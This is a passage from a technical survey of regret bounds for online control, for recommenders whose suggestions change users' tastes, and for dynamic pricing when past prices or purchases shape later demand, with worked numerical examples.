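If outside shocks also move the population, a few tiny probes reveal little about its response. The usual remedy in linear control is to explore first and then commit. *Non-Stochastic Control with Bandit Feedback* (2020) uses this approach when both the losses and the dynamics are unknown. The controller plays random inputs, estimates the system's matrices from the states that follow, and then acts as if the estimates were exact. This method achieves sublinear regret.

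A rough calculation gives the cost of exploring. Suppose exploration lasts N rounds and costs about 1 per round. It leaves an error of about 1/√N in the estimates, and if this adds a similar amount to the loss in every later round, the total is

N + T/√N.

This is lowest when N is about T^(2/3), and regret is then also of order T^(2/3). *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (Hazan, Kakade and Singh, 2019) proved this rate for unknown linear systems with adversarial disturbances and convex losses.

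If the losses are strongly convex, an error in the estimates does less damage. The loss is flat near its minimum, so an error of size e adds only about e². The total becomes N + T/N, which is lowest when N is about √T. Simchowitz (2020), in *Making Non-Stochastic Control (Almost) as Easy as Stochastic*, proved regret of order √T for this case, using a variant of the online Newton step. Up to logarithmic factors, the rates are:

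| Losses | Dynamics known | Dynamics unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Strongly convex | a power of log T | √T |

Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. In general, no algorithm can improve on the √T rate for unknown systems, even if the disturbances are random instead of adversarial.

Logarithmic regret cannot be achieved here because a controller that already performs well may learn nothing more about the system. For example, if yₜ₊₁ = ayₜ + bxₜ and the policy is xₜ = −yₜ, then yₜ₊₁ = (a − b)yₜ, so the data determine only a − b. If a − b = 0.8, the parameters could be a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, or a = 1 and b = 0.2, and the best policy is generally different in the two cases. To distinguish them, the controller has to depart from the policy it currently estimates to be best.

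*Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a condition for fast learning. The controller knows the form of a nonlinear system but not its parameters. If running the optimal policy would reveal all the parameters, policies close to it do so too, and the controller can learn without adding noise to its actions. Over N episodes, its regret then grows only as a power of log N. Otherwise, the paper's bound grows with the square root of the number of interactions. In the linear example, knowing b in advance would meet the condition, because the controller could then calculate a from a − b.

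These episodes are separate trials, such as a robot's repeated attempts at the same task. A platform cannot return its users to their original tastes after each attempt.

Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, combine both kinds of ignorance in a setting where the state is also hidden. The learner sees only rewards, which depend on its actions and on a state with unknown linear dynamics. It plays random sequences of 1 and −1 to estimate how past actions affect rewards, then commits to a plan. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even with these estimates, so the learner uses an approximate solution. Choi and colleagues prove regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In recommendation, not knowing users' preferences can also make some benchmarks unattainable.

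### When the policy changes the dynamics

So far, the platform's policy affects the state but not the rule by which the state evolves. *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) drops this assumption. It gives the example of a famous investor whose strategy changes how the public trades, and so how prices behave. A market model built before the investor adopted the strategy may be wrong afterwards.

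In their framework the state follows

yₜ₊₁ = (A + Δₜ)yₜ + Bxₜ + wₜ,

where the distribution of the random matrix Δₜ depends on the controller's policy. As in performative prediction, there is exactly one stable policy, meaning one that is best for the dynamics it brings about, if the dynamics are not too sensitive to the policy. But sensitivity in early rounds matters more, because later rounds carry its effects forward. If each round multiplies the state by 1.1, a change in the first round has grown to six times its size by round 20. If each round multiplies it by 0.9, only 14% is left.

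For stable systems, a small sum of sensitivities over all rounds is therefore enough. For unstable systems, the sensitivities must also be smaller in earlier rounds. Cai and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, repeated stochastic gradient descent approaches the stable policy, and the expected squared distance to it shrinks like 1/N after N iterations.

This result concerns stability, so it does not bound performative regret. The analysis keeps A and B fixed, so the policy can change how much the dynamics vary but not their average. It does not cover viewers who respond less and less to a platform that pushes them too hard.

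### Incentives for people with unknown costs

Sometimes a planner knows the physical dynamics but not the agents' objectives. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a planner who wants several countries to reduce pollution in shared waters. The planner knows how pollution spreads but not how much each country cares about it or what reducing it costs that country. The planner's only tools are subsidies and taxes.

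At the start of each season, the planner announces payments that depend linearly on pollution and on each country's efforts. The countries respond by playing a Nash equilibrium for that season. The planner then sees a noisy record of the outcome and updates its estimates of the countries' costs. Ordinary least squares would be biased because the noise affects the variables the planner uses to explain behaviour, so Zhang and colleagues subtract a correction based on the known variance of the noise.

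The payments in season h are the ones that would be best if the current estimates were correct, plus a random term proportional to h^(−γ). The exponent γ determines how fast this exploration fades. With n state dimensions, the guaranteed amount of information after h seasons grows like h^(1−2nγ), and the estimates are certain to converge only if γ is below 1/(4n). Zhang and colleagues measure regret as social cost in excess of what a fully informed planner would achieve. Ignoring a very slowly growing factor, their bound on average regret after H seasons is of order

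H^(−1+4nγ) + H^(−2γ).

The first term comes from errors in the estimates and the second from the random payments. If exploration fades faster, the payments distort behaviour less, but the planner also learns less. The two terms shrink at the same rate when γ = 1/(4n + 2), and average regret then falls like H^(−1/(2n+1)). Ignoring constants, reducing average regret to 0.1 takes about 100,000 seasons with two bodies of water and about 100 billion with five.

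The planner also wants taxes and subsidies to cancel out. The bound on the average imbalance shrinks only as the square root of the regret bound, because a small deviation from the minimum of social cost changes that cost much less than it changes the budget.

Zhang and colleagues simulated three countries and two bodies of water, with γ = 0.03. Average regret and the average imbalance both approached zero. A planner that used its estimates without random payments soon stopped learning, and its estimates stayed much less accurate.

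The result depends on the countries treating each season separately. A country that looked ahead might do less than it otherwise would to make the planner overestimate its costs and offer it more.

### Who pays for the probing

Regret measures how much exploration harms the platform or planner. It includes harm to the people experimented on only if the loss function does. Suppose a city set parking prices weekly for ten years (T = 520) and explored for about T^(2/3) weeks, or about 65. Drivers would face random prices in those weeks, and a driver who parked only in an expensive week would gain nothing from cheap weeks later.

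Exploration that fades slowly enough to work can continue beyond the lifetimes of the people it affects. In the pollution simulation, each season is a month. With an exponent of γ = 0.03, the random payments would still be 81% of their initial size after 1,000 months, or about 83 years. With the theoretically best exponent of 0.1, they would be 50%.

If the population has a long memory, a single probe can also do lasting harm. The theory limits this danger by assuming a safe starting point. ProbingOCO needs an action that keeps the population nearly still, and *Non-Stochastic Control with Bandit Feedback* needs a controller already known to stabilise the unknown system. Gibson and Acharya describe early adaptive controllers that lacked such guarantees and tuned themselves during flight by rules of thumb. An experimental X-15 aircraft with one of these controllers crashed in 1967, and decades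 of work on robust adaptive control followed.

A platform that has kept the same policy for a long time can check whether its users' behaviour has settled. If it has, the platform has a safe first action. Other assumptions are harder to check. Accurate predictions under the current policy do not show that the model is right, as the example with a − b = 0.8 shows. Gibson and Acharya make the same point about online regression, where the prediction error can shrink to zero while the parameters remain wrong. The platform also cannot test how people would respond in states they have never been in without putting them in those states. Wang and colleagues' condition for fast learning concerns the optimal policy, which the platform does not yet know.

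## What regret can a recommender achieve when it changes its users' tastes?

The platform in the earlier examples sets how strongly to promote one type of video. Most recommenders instead show a short menu and let the user choose, and each choice affects what the user will pick from later menus. Agarwal and Brown (2022) formulated this as a regret problem in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*.

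### A menu and a memory

In each round, the platform shows k of its n items and the user picks one. Every item has a preference score between λ and 1, where λ > 0. The user picks a given item with probability equal to its score divided by the total score of the k items shown. The scores depend on the user's memory v, which records the share of past choices that went to each item. An adversary sets a reward between 0 and 1 for every item, and the platform sees and earns only the reward of the item the user picks.

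In the 2022 model, all past choices count equally. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) instead multiplies the weight of each past choice by a factor γ every round. After many rounds, each new choice replaces a share s = 1 − γ of the memory, so s is the update speed and the memory lasts about 1/s rounds.

For example, suppose there are four items, two per menu, and s is 0.2. An item with a share vᵢ of the memory has a score of 0.2 + 0.8vᵢ. The memory starts out evenly spread, and the platform shows football and cooking in every round. If the user happens to pick football twice, the numbers change as follows:

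| Round | Football's share of memory | Cooking's share | Football's score | Cooking's score | Chance of picking football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 59% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.616 | 0.328 | 65% |

If the user had picked cooking in round 1, the probability of football in round 2 would have been 41%. An early chance event can therefore shape later tastes. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) compares this kind of reinforcement to ants following the scent trails of earlier ants.

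### Which choice patterns are within reach

A choice pattern x gives each item i a share xᵢ of the user's choices. The platform can choose its menus at random, and the 2024 paper gives an exact test of which patterns it can bring about at the current memory. Suppose it shows menu K with probability z_K, and let S_K be the menu's total score. Then

xᵢ = fᵢ · (sum of z_K/S_K over the menus that contain i),

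where fᵢ is the item's score. The ratio xᵢ/fᵢ therefore measures how much menu space item i needs. Adding up these ratios over all items counts every menu k times, and no item can appear on a menu more than once. So a pattern is within reach only if

xᵢ/fᵢ ≤ (1/k) · Σⱼ xⱼ/fⱼ for every item i.

The platform can produce any pattern that passes this test by repeatedly filling menus with the k items that still need the most space.

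In round 1 of the example, football can get at most half of the choices, because it always competes with an equally attractive item. By round 3 the platform can raise that share to 60%, but only by first changing the user's tastes.

### Two benchmarks that no recommender can match

One possible benchmark is the best pattern the platform can achieve when the user's memory is in its original, evenly spread state. Agarwal and Brown proved in 2022 that regret against this benchmark can grow linearly even if the platform knows how the scores work.

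Their proof uses two-item menus and a memory in which all past choices count equally. Suppose item A earns 1 per pick in the first half of the run, item B earns 10 per pick in the second half, and no other item earns anything. B's score starts at about 1/2 and falls in proportion to A's share of the memory, while every other item's score stays at about 1/2 or above. If the user kept their original tastes, they would pick A and B equally often from a menu of the two, earning the recommender an average of 0.5 per round in the first half and 5 in the second.

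But if the user really picks A half the time during the first half of the run, A still fills at least a quarter of the memory at the end. B's score therefore never exceeds 0.375, so B gets at most 3/7 of the choices and earns at most 4.29 per round. The platform's best strategy is to keep A off the menu in the first half, which earns nothing in that half and at most 5 per round afterwards. Its regret is still at least T/4.

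A platform also cannot match the best fixed menu or the best fixed random mixture of menus. A menu may do well late in the run only because the user has been choosing from it since the start, so a platform that used a more profitable menu in the early rounds cannot catch up in time.

### Patterns that stay within reach

Agarwal and Brown therefore compare the platform only with patterns that it can produce at every possible memory, which they call the everywhere instantaneously realizable distributions, or the EIRD set. A platform could have maintained any such pattern from the first round, so regret against this set is a form of policy regret.

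The test above shows how large the set is. It is hardest to pass for an item whose score is at the minimum λ while all the others have a score of 1. The condition then becomes (k − 1)xᵢ/λ ≤ 1 − xᵢ, or

xᵢ ≤ λ/(λ + k − 1).

The EIRD set contains every pattern in which no item exceeds this share. If the scores can take these extreme values, the set contains no other patterns.

The shares must add up to 1, so the limit must be at least 1/n. This requires λ ≥ (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is 2/9 for menus of three from ten items. An item with a score of 2/9 gets exactly a tenth of the choices if it is always shown with two items with scores of 1. If λ is slightly higher than 2/9, the set contains little more than the even pattern. At λ = 0.3 the limit is 13%, so a platform can have no regret even though users pick its most profitable item only 13% of the time.

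The benchmark is less restrictive for large catalogues. With 1,000 items, menus of three and λ = 0.09, the set includes every even spread over 24 or more items. Agarwal and Brown showed that mixtures of such spreads can approximate any sufficiently diverse pattern. They see this as an argument for diverse recommendations, because a user who has gone far down a "rabbit hole" can be hard to bring back. If all choices count equally and a user has picked football 1,000 times in a row, the user must make 9,000 other choices to reduce football's share of the memory to 10%.

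### Learning the scores under long memory

The platform does not know the scores in advance, so the 2022 algorithm measures them at memories close to an even spread and extrapolates to other memories. This works if the scores have a suitable form, such as polynomials of limited degree. The algorithm then optimises its menus with a variant of FKM, the bandit method that NestedBCO also uses. The 2022 algorithm's regret against sufficiently diverse patterns in the EIRD set is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

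Extrapolation is necessary because a memory that never fades becomes harder to change over time. After t rounds, reducing an item's share by 0.2 takes at least 0.2t more rounds. Taking the memory through 100 states that all differ from each other by this much therefore takes at least 1.2⁹⁹ rounds, or about 69 million.

The 2024 algorithm doesn't extrapolate, so it only needs the scores to change at a limited rate L as the memory changes. Whenever the memory has moved noticeably, the algorithm measures the scores again. It shows a series of menus that all include one common item, and compares how often the user picks each of the other items with how often the user picks the common one. If the memory lasts about T^c rounds, with c between 0 and 1, regret against the EIRD set is of order

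(n/λ)^(3/2) · L^(1/4) · T^(1−c/4),

again up to logarithmic factors. When c is 1, the rate is T^(3/4), as in the 2022 paper.

For a single user, these guarantees are very weak. With n = 10, λ = 0.3, L = 1 and c = 1, the regret bound falls below T only after about 1.4 billion rounds, ignoring constants. Someone who picked 100 items a day for 50 years would make fewer than two million choices.

### When familiarity raises the score

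If old choices fade, the platform can deliberately move the memory and compete with patterns outside the EIRD set. Agarwal and Brown prove this for scores that are scale-bounded, meaning that each one stays within a factor σ of a straight line in the item's share of the memory:

(1/σ)·((1 − λ)vᵢ + λ) ≤ fᵢ(v) ≤ σ·((1 − λ)vᵢ + λ).

The scores in the football example lie exactly on such a line, so σ is 1. The new benchmark is the smoothed simplex, the set of patterns made by mixing any pattern with a share φ of the even pattern. The proof sets φ = 4kλσ² and requires σ to be at most √(n/(2k)).

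With ten items, menus of three, σ = 1 and λ = 0.01, φ is 0.12, and the benchmark includes patterns in which one item gets 89% of the choices. When the memory is spread evenly, an item gets only a third of the choices even if it is on every menu. But once it fills 89% of the memory, showing it with the two least familiar items gives it about 95% of the choices, so the platform can keep it at 89%.

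The EIRD set is empty in this case. When the other nine items share the memory equally, an item that the user has never picked can get at most 4% of the choices. The same limit applies to each of the ten items, so their shares could add up to at most 40%, rather than the required 100%.

For a memory lasting T^c rounds, regret against the smoothed simplex is of order

n⁴L · (T^(1−c/2) + T^(1/2+c/2)).

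The first term arises because the platform has only about T^c rounds to measure the scores before the memory moves on. The second arises because moving the memory takes about T^c rounds, which leaves time for only about T^(1−c) separate decisions. The rates in T compare as follows:

| Memory lasts about | Regret against the EIRD set | Regret against the smoothed simplex |
|---|---|---|
| T^(1/4) rounds | T^(15/16) | T^(7/8) |
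| T^(1/2) rounds | T^(7/8) | T^(3/4) |
| T^(3/4) rounds | T^(13/16) | T^(7/8) |
| T rounds | T^(3/4) | Linear |

The last entry is unavoidable because an adversary can change the rewards late in the run, when the platform can no longer move the memory far enough.

The theorem gives no guarantee if users get bored enough with an item that its score is lower when it fills the whole memory than when it is absent. In that case, the definition of scale-bounded scores forces λσ² above 1, so φ is also above 1 and the theorem doesn't apply. *Influential Bandits* (2025) points out that recommending the same item repeatedly can either tire users or increase their interest. The results for the EIRD set still apply when users get bored, because they allow scores to fall with exposure.

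Without some such structure, finding the best pattern can be NP-hard even when the platform knows the scores and the rewards never change. Agarwal and Brown prove this for patterns that can sustain themselves, meaning those within reach when the memory matches them. The problem remains NP-hard even if an error of order 1/n is allowed. In their proof, only one item earns a reward, and the others represent the nodes of a network. The rewarded item's score is high only if the items that fill much of the memory have no links between them, and the score increases with the number of these items. To find the best tastes for the user, the platform would therefore need to find the largest set of unlinked nodes, which is a classic hard problem.

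### Why short memory can be harder to learn

When the memory lasts only a few rounds, it changes before the platform can measure the scores. Scale-bounded scores still help, because the platform doesn't need to measure them. Agarwal and Brown's algorithm for this case picks one item and shows it for about T^(2/3)/s consecutive rounds, alongside the items least present in the memory. The item becomes familiar, and the user chooses it most of the time. The algorithm treats the whole period as a single pull of a bandit arm.

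If s is fixed, this leaves about T^(1/3) decisions, each counting for T^(2/3) rounds, so regret is of order √(T^(1/3)) · T^(2/3) = T^(5/6). The guarantee requires the distribution of rewards to change at most once per period and λ to be at least σ²k/n. It also uses a larger φ of 3λk³σ⁶, so with menus of three, φ can be below 1 only if the catalogue has more than 243 items.

Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can keep regret low for arbitrary smooth scores, even when regret is measured against the EIRD set and rewards never change. The obstacle is a lack of information, so more computing power would not help.

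If γ is 1/4, each choice outweighs all earlier ones combined, so the memory reveals the exact order of recent choices. With 1,024 items, the last five choices determine the scores in their construction, which gives about 10¹⁵ possible histories. The platform shows 512 items at a time, and only one item earns a reward. For each history, the rewarded item and 510 others score 1/513, and the remaining items score 1. The 510 others are a new random selection for each history, so what the platform learns from one history doesn't help it with the next.

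The best menu contains all 511 low-scoring items and one high-scoring item. The user then picks the rewarded item with probability 1/1,024. Any other menu includes at least two high-scoring items, which lowers the probability to at most 1/1,536. In a history it has not seen before, the platform almost certainly shows a wrong menu and loses at least a third of the reward it could have earned.

The published proof assumes that the platform rarely returns to the same history, but the platform could return more often than the proof allows by always filling the free place on the menu with the same item, which the user would pick about half the time. Even then, about half of all five-choice histories would include at least three picks of other items. There are more than a billion such histories, so the barrier remains, though for fewer rounds than the proof implies.

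The example is extreme, because few recommenders show half their catalogue at once and because its scores can change very steeply with the memory. But it shows that smoothness alone is not enough when the memory is short.

### What changes when the platform knows the scores

This barrier disappears if the platform can look up the scores for any memory. Brown and colleagues study this case with NestedOCO, assuming that the platform also sees the whole loss function after each round. They replace the user's random picks with their probabilities, so that the memory follows

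vₜ = (1 − s)vₜ₋₁ + s·pₜ,

where pₜ is the choice pattern in round t. This removes the randomness that makes a single user's memory hard to steer.

By their Theorem 7, regret against the EIRD set is of order √(T/s) if λ is greater than (k − 1)/(n − 1). The platform can produce any pattern in the set in any round, so it can always move the memory a share s of the way towards that pattern, which makes the dynamics locally controllable with ρ = s.

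The loss depends on the choices pₜ, so Brown and colleagues again run NestedOCO on a substitute, the loss at the memory vₜ. The choices differ from the previous memory by (vₜ − vₜ₋₁)/s, and the resulting error adds another term of order √(T/s) to the bound. If the update speed varies from round to round but never falls below some minimum, that minimum replaces s in the bound.

Theorem 8 covers scale-bounded scores and the smoothed simplex, where the guaranteed reach is smaller and the regret bound is of order √(T/(sλφ)). Ignoring constants, for a million rounds with s = 0.1, the bound is about 3,200 under Theorem 7. Under Theorem 8, with λ = 0.01 and φ = 0.12, it is about 91,000. Halving λ brings the benchmark closer to the full set of patterns but doubles the bound, because φ is proportional to λ.

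The bound relies only on the platform being able to reach choice patterns within a distance of λφ = 0.0012 of the current memory, but in the ten-item example the platform can raise an item's share of choices from 10% to 33% in a single round.

### When any recommendation becomes a favourite

Other models of taste change lead to different conclusions about how hard the platform's problem is. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a user's taste p and an item q as arrows of length 1. The user's affinity for the item is the cosine of the angle between them. After the user consumes the item, the taste becomes

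p + η · (affinity) · q,

rescaled to length 1, where η measures how impressionable the user is. People therefore move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

The platform shows one item at a time, and its reward is the user's affinity for that item, which is the cosine of the angle between the user's taste vector and the item's vector. If it keeps showing the same item, the tangent of this angle shrinks by a factor of 1 + η per round. With η = 0.1, an affinity of 0.1 rises above 0.9 after 32 rounds. Total regret, measured against a perfect affinity of 1, levels off at about 18 however long the run lasts. This works with any item the user likes even slightly, so low regret is little evidence that the platform knows its users well.

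The drawback is that users who start with different tastes but see the same item end up with the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. They therefore propose a different reward, the cosine of the angle between the user's current and original tastes. Under this reward, repeatedly showing any single item gives linear regret unless the item matches the original taste exactly. If the closest item is 30 degrees from the original taste and the platform keeps showing it, the user's taste converges to that item, and the platform eventually loses 0.13 in reward per round.

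Choosing items at random can solve this problem. Suppose there are two items, 30 degrees to either side of the original taste, and the platform shows each half the time. Their pulls balance, and the taste stays close to where it started. Regret is then of order log T with high probability, if the user becomes less impressionable over time. This works only if the items are close enough to the original taste. If they are 60 degrees to either side, the original taste is no longer stable, and the user drifts away from it. The platform must also know the original taste or infer it from early reactions, which themselves change the taste.

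### Users who withhold clicks

Users may also try to protect their own tastes. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a user's opinion as a number between −1 and 1. In their main numerical example, when a user clicks on a recommendation, their new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion (25%), their current opinion (20%) and the recommended content (55%). A user who doesn't click drifts back towards their original opinion.

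A user who starts with an opinion of −1 and always clicks on content at +1 ends up with an opinion of 0.375. If the user instead clicks less and less over time, their opinion returns to −1, but they eventually stop using the platform. A third strategy is to cut back only when the opinion has moved too far. With a tolerance of 0.1, checked every eight rounds, the user settles on clicking in two of every eight rounds, and their opinion is within about 0.01 of the original at each check.

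Mollabagher and Naghizadeh measure a user's utility as the benefit of clicking minus a penalty for the final change of opinion. If every click is worth the same and both goals have equal weight, the third strategy gives a utility of about 0.12, compared with −0.19 for always clicking and 0 for giving up. But the penalty counts the opinion only at the end of a block, so it leaves out the larger change within the block. After the two clicks in each block, the user's opinion is about 0.32, almost as far from −1 as if the user had always clicked.

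Their analysis also assumes that the platform keeps recommending the same content. In practice, users may withhold clicks to change what it recommends. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) describes a horror fan who also enjoys some comedies. If the fan clicks on both, the platform infers that they will click on anything and recommends everything equally. The fan can get more horror by skipping the comedies. A music-player experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that people do adapt in this way.

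In the menu model, users can't skip items they like in order to influence future menus, because they must pick something in every round and they pick according to the scores. If they could, the platform's measurements would reflect both their tastes and their plans for future menus. A change in how the platform responds to clicks could then change the measured scores even if users' tastes stayed the same.

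## How should a seller set prices when past prices change demand?

Prices, like recommendations, affect what people do later. Customers who stocked up during a sale buy less afterwards, and those who remember last month's price may resent an increase. Some hold out for discounts, much as users withhold clicks to improve their recommendations. Pricing can be hard even when past prices don't affect demand, because profit is often not concave in the price, and methods that adjust the price step by step to increase profit are then not guaranteed in general to find the most profitable one.

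### Choosing the purchase instead of the price

*Watch and Learn* (Roth, Ullman and Wu, 2015) studies a seller who does not know how much the buyer values the goods, but can post prices and see what the buyer purchases. The buyer chooses the bundle x that maximises v(x) − p · x, where v is the buyer's valuation and p is the vector of prices.

In their example there is one good, v(x) = √x, and each unit costs the seller 1 to produce. The buyer purchases 1/(4p²) units at price p, so the profit is

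1/(4p) − 1/(4p²).

The seller's profit as a function of price is highest at p = 2 but stops being concave above p = 3. To sell x units, the seller has to charge 1/(2√x), so profit as a function of quantity is √x/2 − x. This function is concave everywhere and is highest at x = 1/16, where the price is again 2.

The change of variable works for many goods if v is concave and homogeneous of some degree k, meaning that doubling the bundle multiplies its value by 2ᵏ. The most profitable prices that induce a bundle x are the gradient ∇v(x), and Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives the revenue at those prices:

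∇v(x) · x = k·v(x).

Profit is therefore k·v(x) − c(x), which is concave whenever the production cost c is convex.

The seller still has to find prices that induce a chosen bundle x̂. Roth and colleagues do this by trial and error, raising the price of any good the buyer purchases too much of and lowering the price of any good the buyer purchases too little of. This is gradient descent on the function

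g(p) = max over x of [v(x) − p · (x − x̂)],

which is convex in p. Its slope at p is x̂ minus the buyer's actual purchase, so the seller can follow it downhill without knowing v. If v is strongly concave, prices close to the minimum of g induce a bundle close to x̂.

An outer algorithm then searches for the most profitable bundle, treating the profit from each as a noisy measurement. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it tries about d^4.5 bundles for d goods, or 32,000 for ten goods, and each bundle needs its own search for prices. The theorem bounds the number of observations the seller needs to find nearly optimal prices, but not the profit lost during the search, so it is not a regret bound.

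The method does not cover linear valuations, because they are not strongly concave. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (Amin, Cummings and colleagues, 2014) had already given an efficient algorithm for a buyer with a linear valuation and a fixed budget.

### When buyers keep reserves

Brown and colleagues add memory to this model. The buyer holds a reserve y of each good and consumes a share s of it every round. The buyer then purchases x to maximise

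v((1 − s)y + x) − p · x.

At the maximum, the gradient of v at the new reserve equals p. The price therefore determines the buyer's reserve after the purchase, regardless of how much was left before, unless the leftover stock already exceeds that reserve. To keep the reserve at y, the seller charges ∇v(y). The buyer then replaces the share s that was consumed, and the revenue is s·k·v(y).

For example, let v(y) = 2√y, which has degree k = 1/2, and suppose the reserve is 4 and s is 0.5. The buyer consumes 2 units and has 2 left. The price that restores the reserve is v′(4) = 1/√4 = 0.5. At this price the buyer maximises 2√(2 + x) − 0.5x, and the first-order condition

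1/√(2 + x) = 0.5

gives x = 2. Revenue is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches s·k·v(4) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 4.

If each unit costs 0.25 to produce, a reserve of 4 is also the most profitable one to maintain, with a profit of 0.5 per round. If the seller cuts the price to 0.4 for one round, the buyer purchases 4.25 units to fill the reserve to 6.25, and profit rises to 0.64. When the price returns to 0.5, the buyer needs only 0.875 units and profit falls to 0.22. The sale therefore looks successful after its first round, but the two rounds together earn 0.86, compared with 1 if the price had stayed at 0.5.

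To choose prices over time, Brown and colleagues run NestedOCO on the surrogate reward

s·k·v(y) − c(s·y).

This is the profit from holding the reserve at y, and it is concave in y. When the reserve changes, actual revenue differs from the surrogate by (1 − s)∇v(yₜ) · (yₜ − yₜ₋₁), which stays small because NestedOCO takes small steps. The seller can raise the reserve by any amount in one round, but the reserve can fall only as fast as the buyer consumes it. The dynamics are therefore locally controllable with ρ = s.

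Regret is measured against the best stable reserve, the one most profitable to maintain throughout. An adversary may change the production costs and the share consumed every round, as long as the share never falls below s. If the difference in v between any two reserves is at most a constant times the distance between them raised to the power α, regret is of order T^(1−α/2) for a fixed s. When α is 1, this is √T, or √(T/s) with the dependence on s included. The valuation 2√y is so steep near zero that its α is only 1/2, which gives a rate of T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 31,600 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for α = 1.

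This result assumes that the seller knows v and that the buyer thinks only about the current round. If a buyer expected the price to stay at 0.5 and cared equally about later rounds, each extra unit bought now would save buying half a unit next round. The extra unit would effectively cost 0.25, so this buyer would hold a reserve of 16 instead of 4 and buy 8 units per round instead of 2.

### When buyers remember earlier prices

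Customers often compare a price with what they are used to paying, which economists call the reference price. Demand rises when the current price is below the reference price and falls when it is above. In the most common model, the reference price moves a share s of the way towards the current price every round. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* (Agrawal and Tang, 2024) instead uses the average of all past prices, because websites now show customers long price histories.

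The two kinds of memory call for different pricing. Suppose prices lie between 0 and 1, and demand at price p and reference price r is

1 − 0.6p + 0.4(r − p).

The best fixed price is 0.833, which earns about 4,167 over 10,000 rounds. Suppose the reference price starts at 0.95 and the seller charges 0.95 for the first half of the rounds and 0.70 for the second. If customers average all past prices, the reference price is still 0.825 at the end, so the lower price looks like a bargain for 5,000 rounds and the plan earns about 4,315. But if the reference price moves a tenth of the way toward the current price each round, the bargain effect adds only 0.7 in total, and the plan earns about 4,073, less than the fixed price.

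Agrawal and Tang proved that when customers average all past prices, every fixed price can fall short of the best price path by an amount that grows linearly with T. When customers adjust gradually instead, the shortfall stays below a constant, according to a 2022 result by den Boer and Keskin that Agrawal and Tang cite. That result assumes linear demand and customers who react to price increases at least as strongly as to cuts.

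When the reference price is the average of past prices, the best path never raises the price if customers react to cuts at least as strongly as to increases. Suppose the reactions are equally strong and a seller charges a low price p in round k and a higher price q in the next. Swapping them leaves every later reference price unchanged, since both prices count equally in the average. The swap increases revenue by h(q − p)r/(k + 1), where h is the strength of the reaction and r is the reference price in round k, because the customers who see the lower price have just seen the higher one. If customers react more strongly to increases, some path without price rises still earns within about log T of the best path's revenue.

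The seller can learn such a path even though the price changes almost every round. Agrawal and Tang show that two numbers, C₁ and C₂, determine a nearly optimal path, and that the price with the highest immediate revenue is C₁r + C₂ when the reference price r is high enough. The seller therefore estimates this revenue-maximizing price at two such reference prices and solves for C₁ and C₂. In the example, the estimated price is 0.68 when r is 0.9 and 0.70 when r is 1, so C₁ is 0.2 and C₂ is 0.5.

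The algorithm has to explore early, while a few prices can still shift the average of past prices. Revenue is flat near its peak, so small errors in the estimates reduce it only slightly, just as small errors add little loss in linear control with strongly convex losses. Exploring for about √T rounds is therefore enough, and regret against the best price path is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in general, even when customers ignore past prices.

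### When one sale affects the next customer

A sale can also change the conditions that other customers face. Each order a workshop accepts, for example, may lengthen the delivery time for the next customer. Zou, Li and Zheng (2026), in *Pricing Today, Shaping Tomorrow*, measure this effect by the purchase shadow b, which is expected future revenue after a sale minus expected future revenue without one. The best price maximises

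(p + b) × probability of a sale.

If customers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best price is (1 − b)/2, where b is the change in later revenue from each sale. A seller who ignored later revenue would charge 0.5, but if each sale reduces it by 0.2 (b = −0.2), the best price is 0.6.

The seller doesn't know b in advance. Zou and colleagues estimate it by comparing the states that follow purchases with those that follow refusals. They prove sublinear regret against a seller who knows the valuations and the dynamics and whose prices generate their own sequence of states. In a simulated workload system, their method had 41% lower regret on average than one that adjusted prices to the current workload but ignored how a sale changes that workload. The model has a fixed number of states and requires the seller to observe them often enough. This is impossible when the reference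 price is an average that each new price changes less and less.

### Buyers who hold out for a lower price

On some advertising exchanges, one advertiser may be the only bidder for thousands of slots a day. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that such a buyer can exploit a seller who learns prices from the buyer's responses. Suppose each slot is worth 0.8 to the buyer, but the buyer rejects every price above 0.1. An algorithm with low external regret will learn to charge about 0.1. Its regret is low because no other fixed price would have earned more from those responses, but the seller receives about 0.7 less per round than the slot is worth to the buyer.

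Policy regret, as Arora and colleagues define it, doesn't measure this loss either. It holds the buyer's rule fixed whatever the seller does, so a buyer who rejects every price above 0.1 is assumed to reject a constant price of 0.8 too. But the buyer adopted this rule only because the algorithm rewards it. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from a truthful buyer. If the item is always worth v to the buyer, this benchmark is vT.

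Their simplest algorithm starts at a price of 1 and multiplies the price by √T/(1 + √T) after every rejection. The price never rises again, so the buyer has to weigh the surplus lost by waiting against a slightly lower price in all later rounds. How long the buyer waits depends on the buyer's discount factor γ. With T = 10,000 and v = 0.8, the outcomes are:

| Discount factor γ | Rejections before the first purchase | Price from then on | Strategic regret |
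|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32 | 0.73 | about 750 |
| 0.99 | 92 | 0.40 | about 4,030 |

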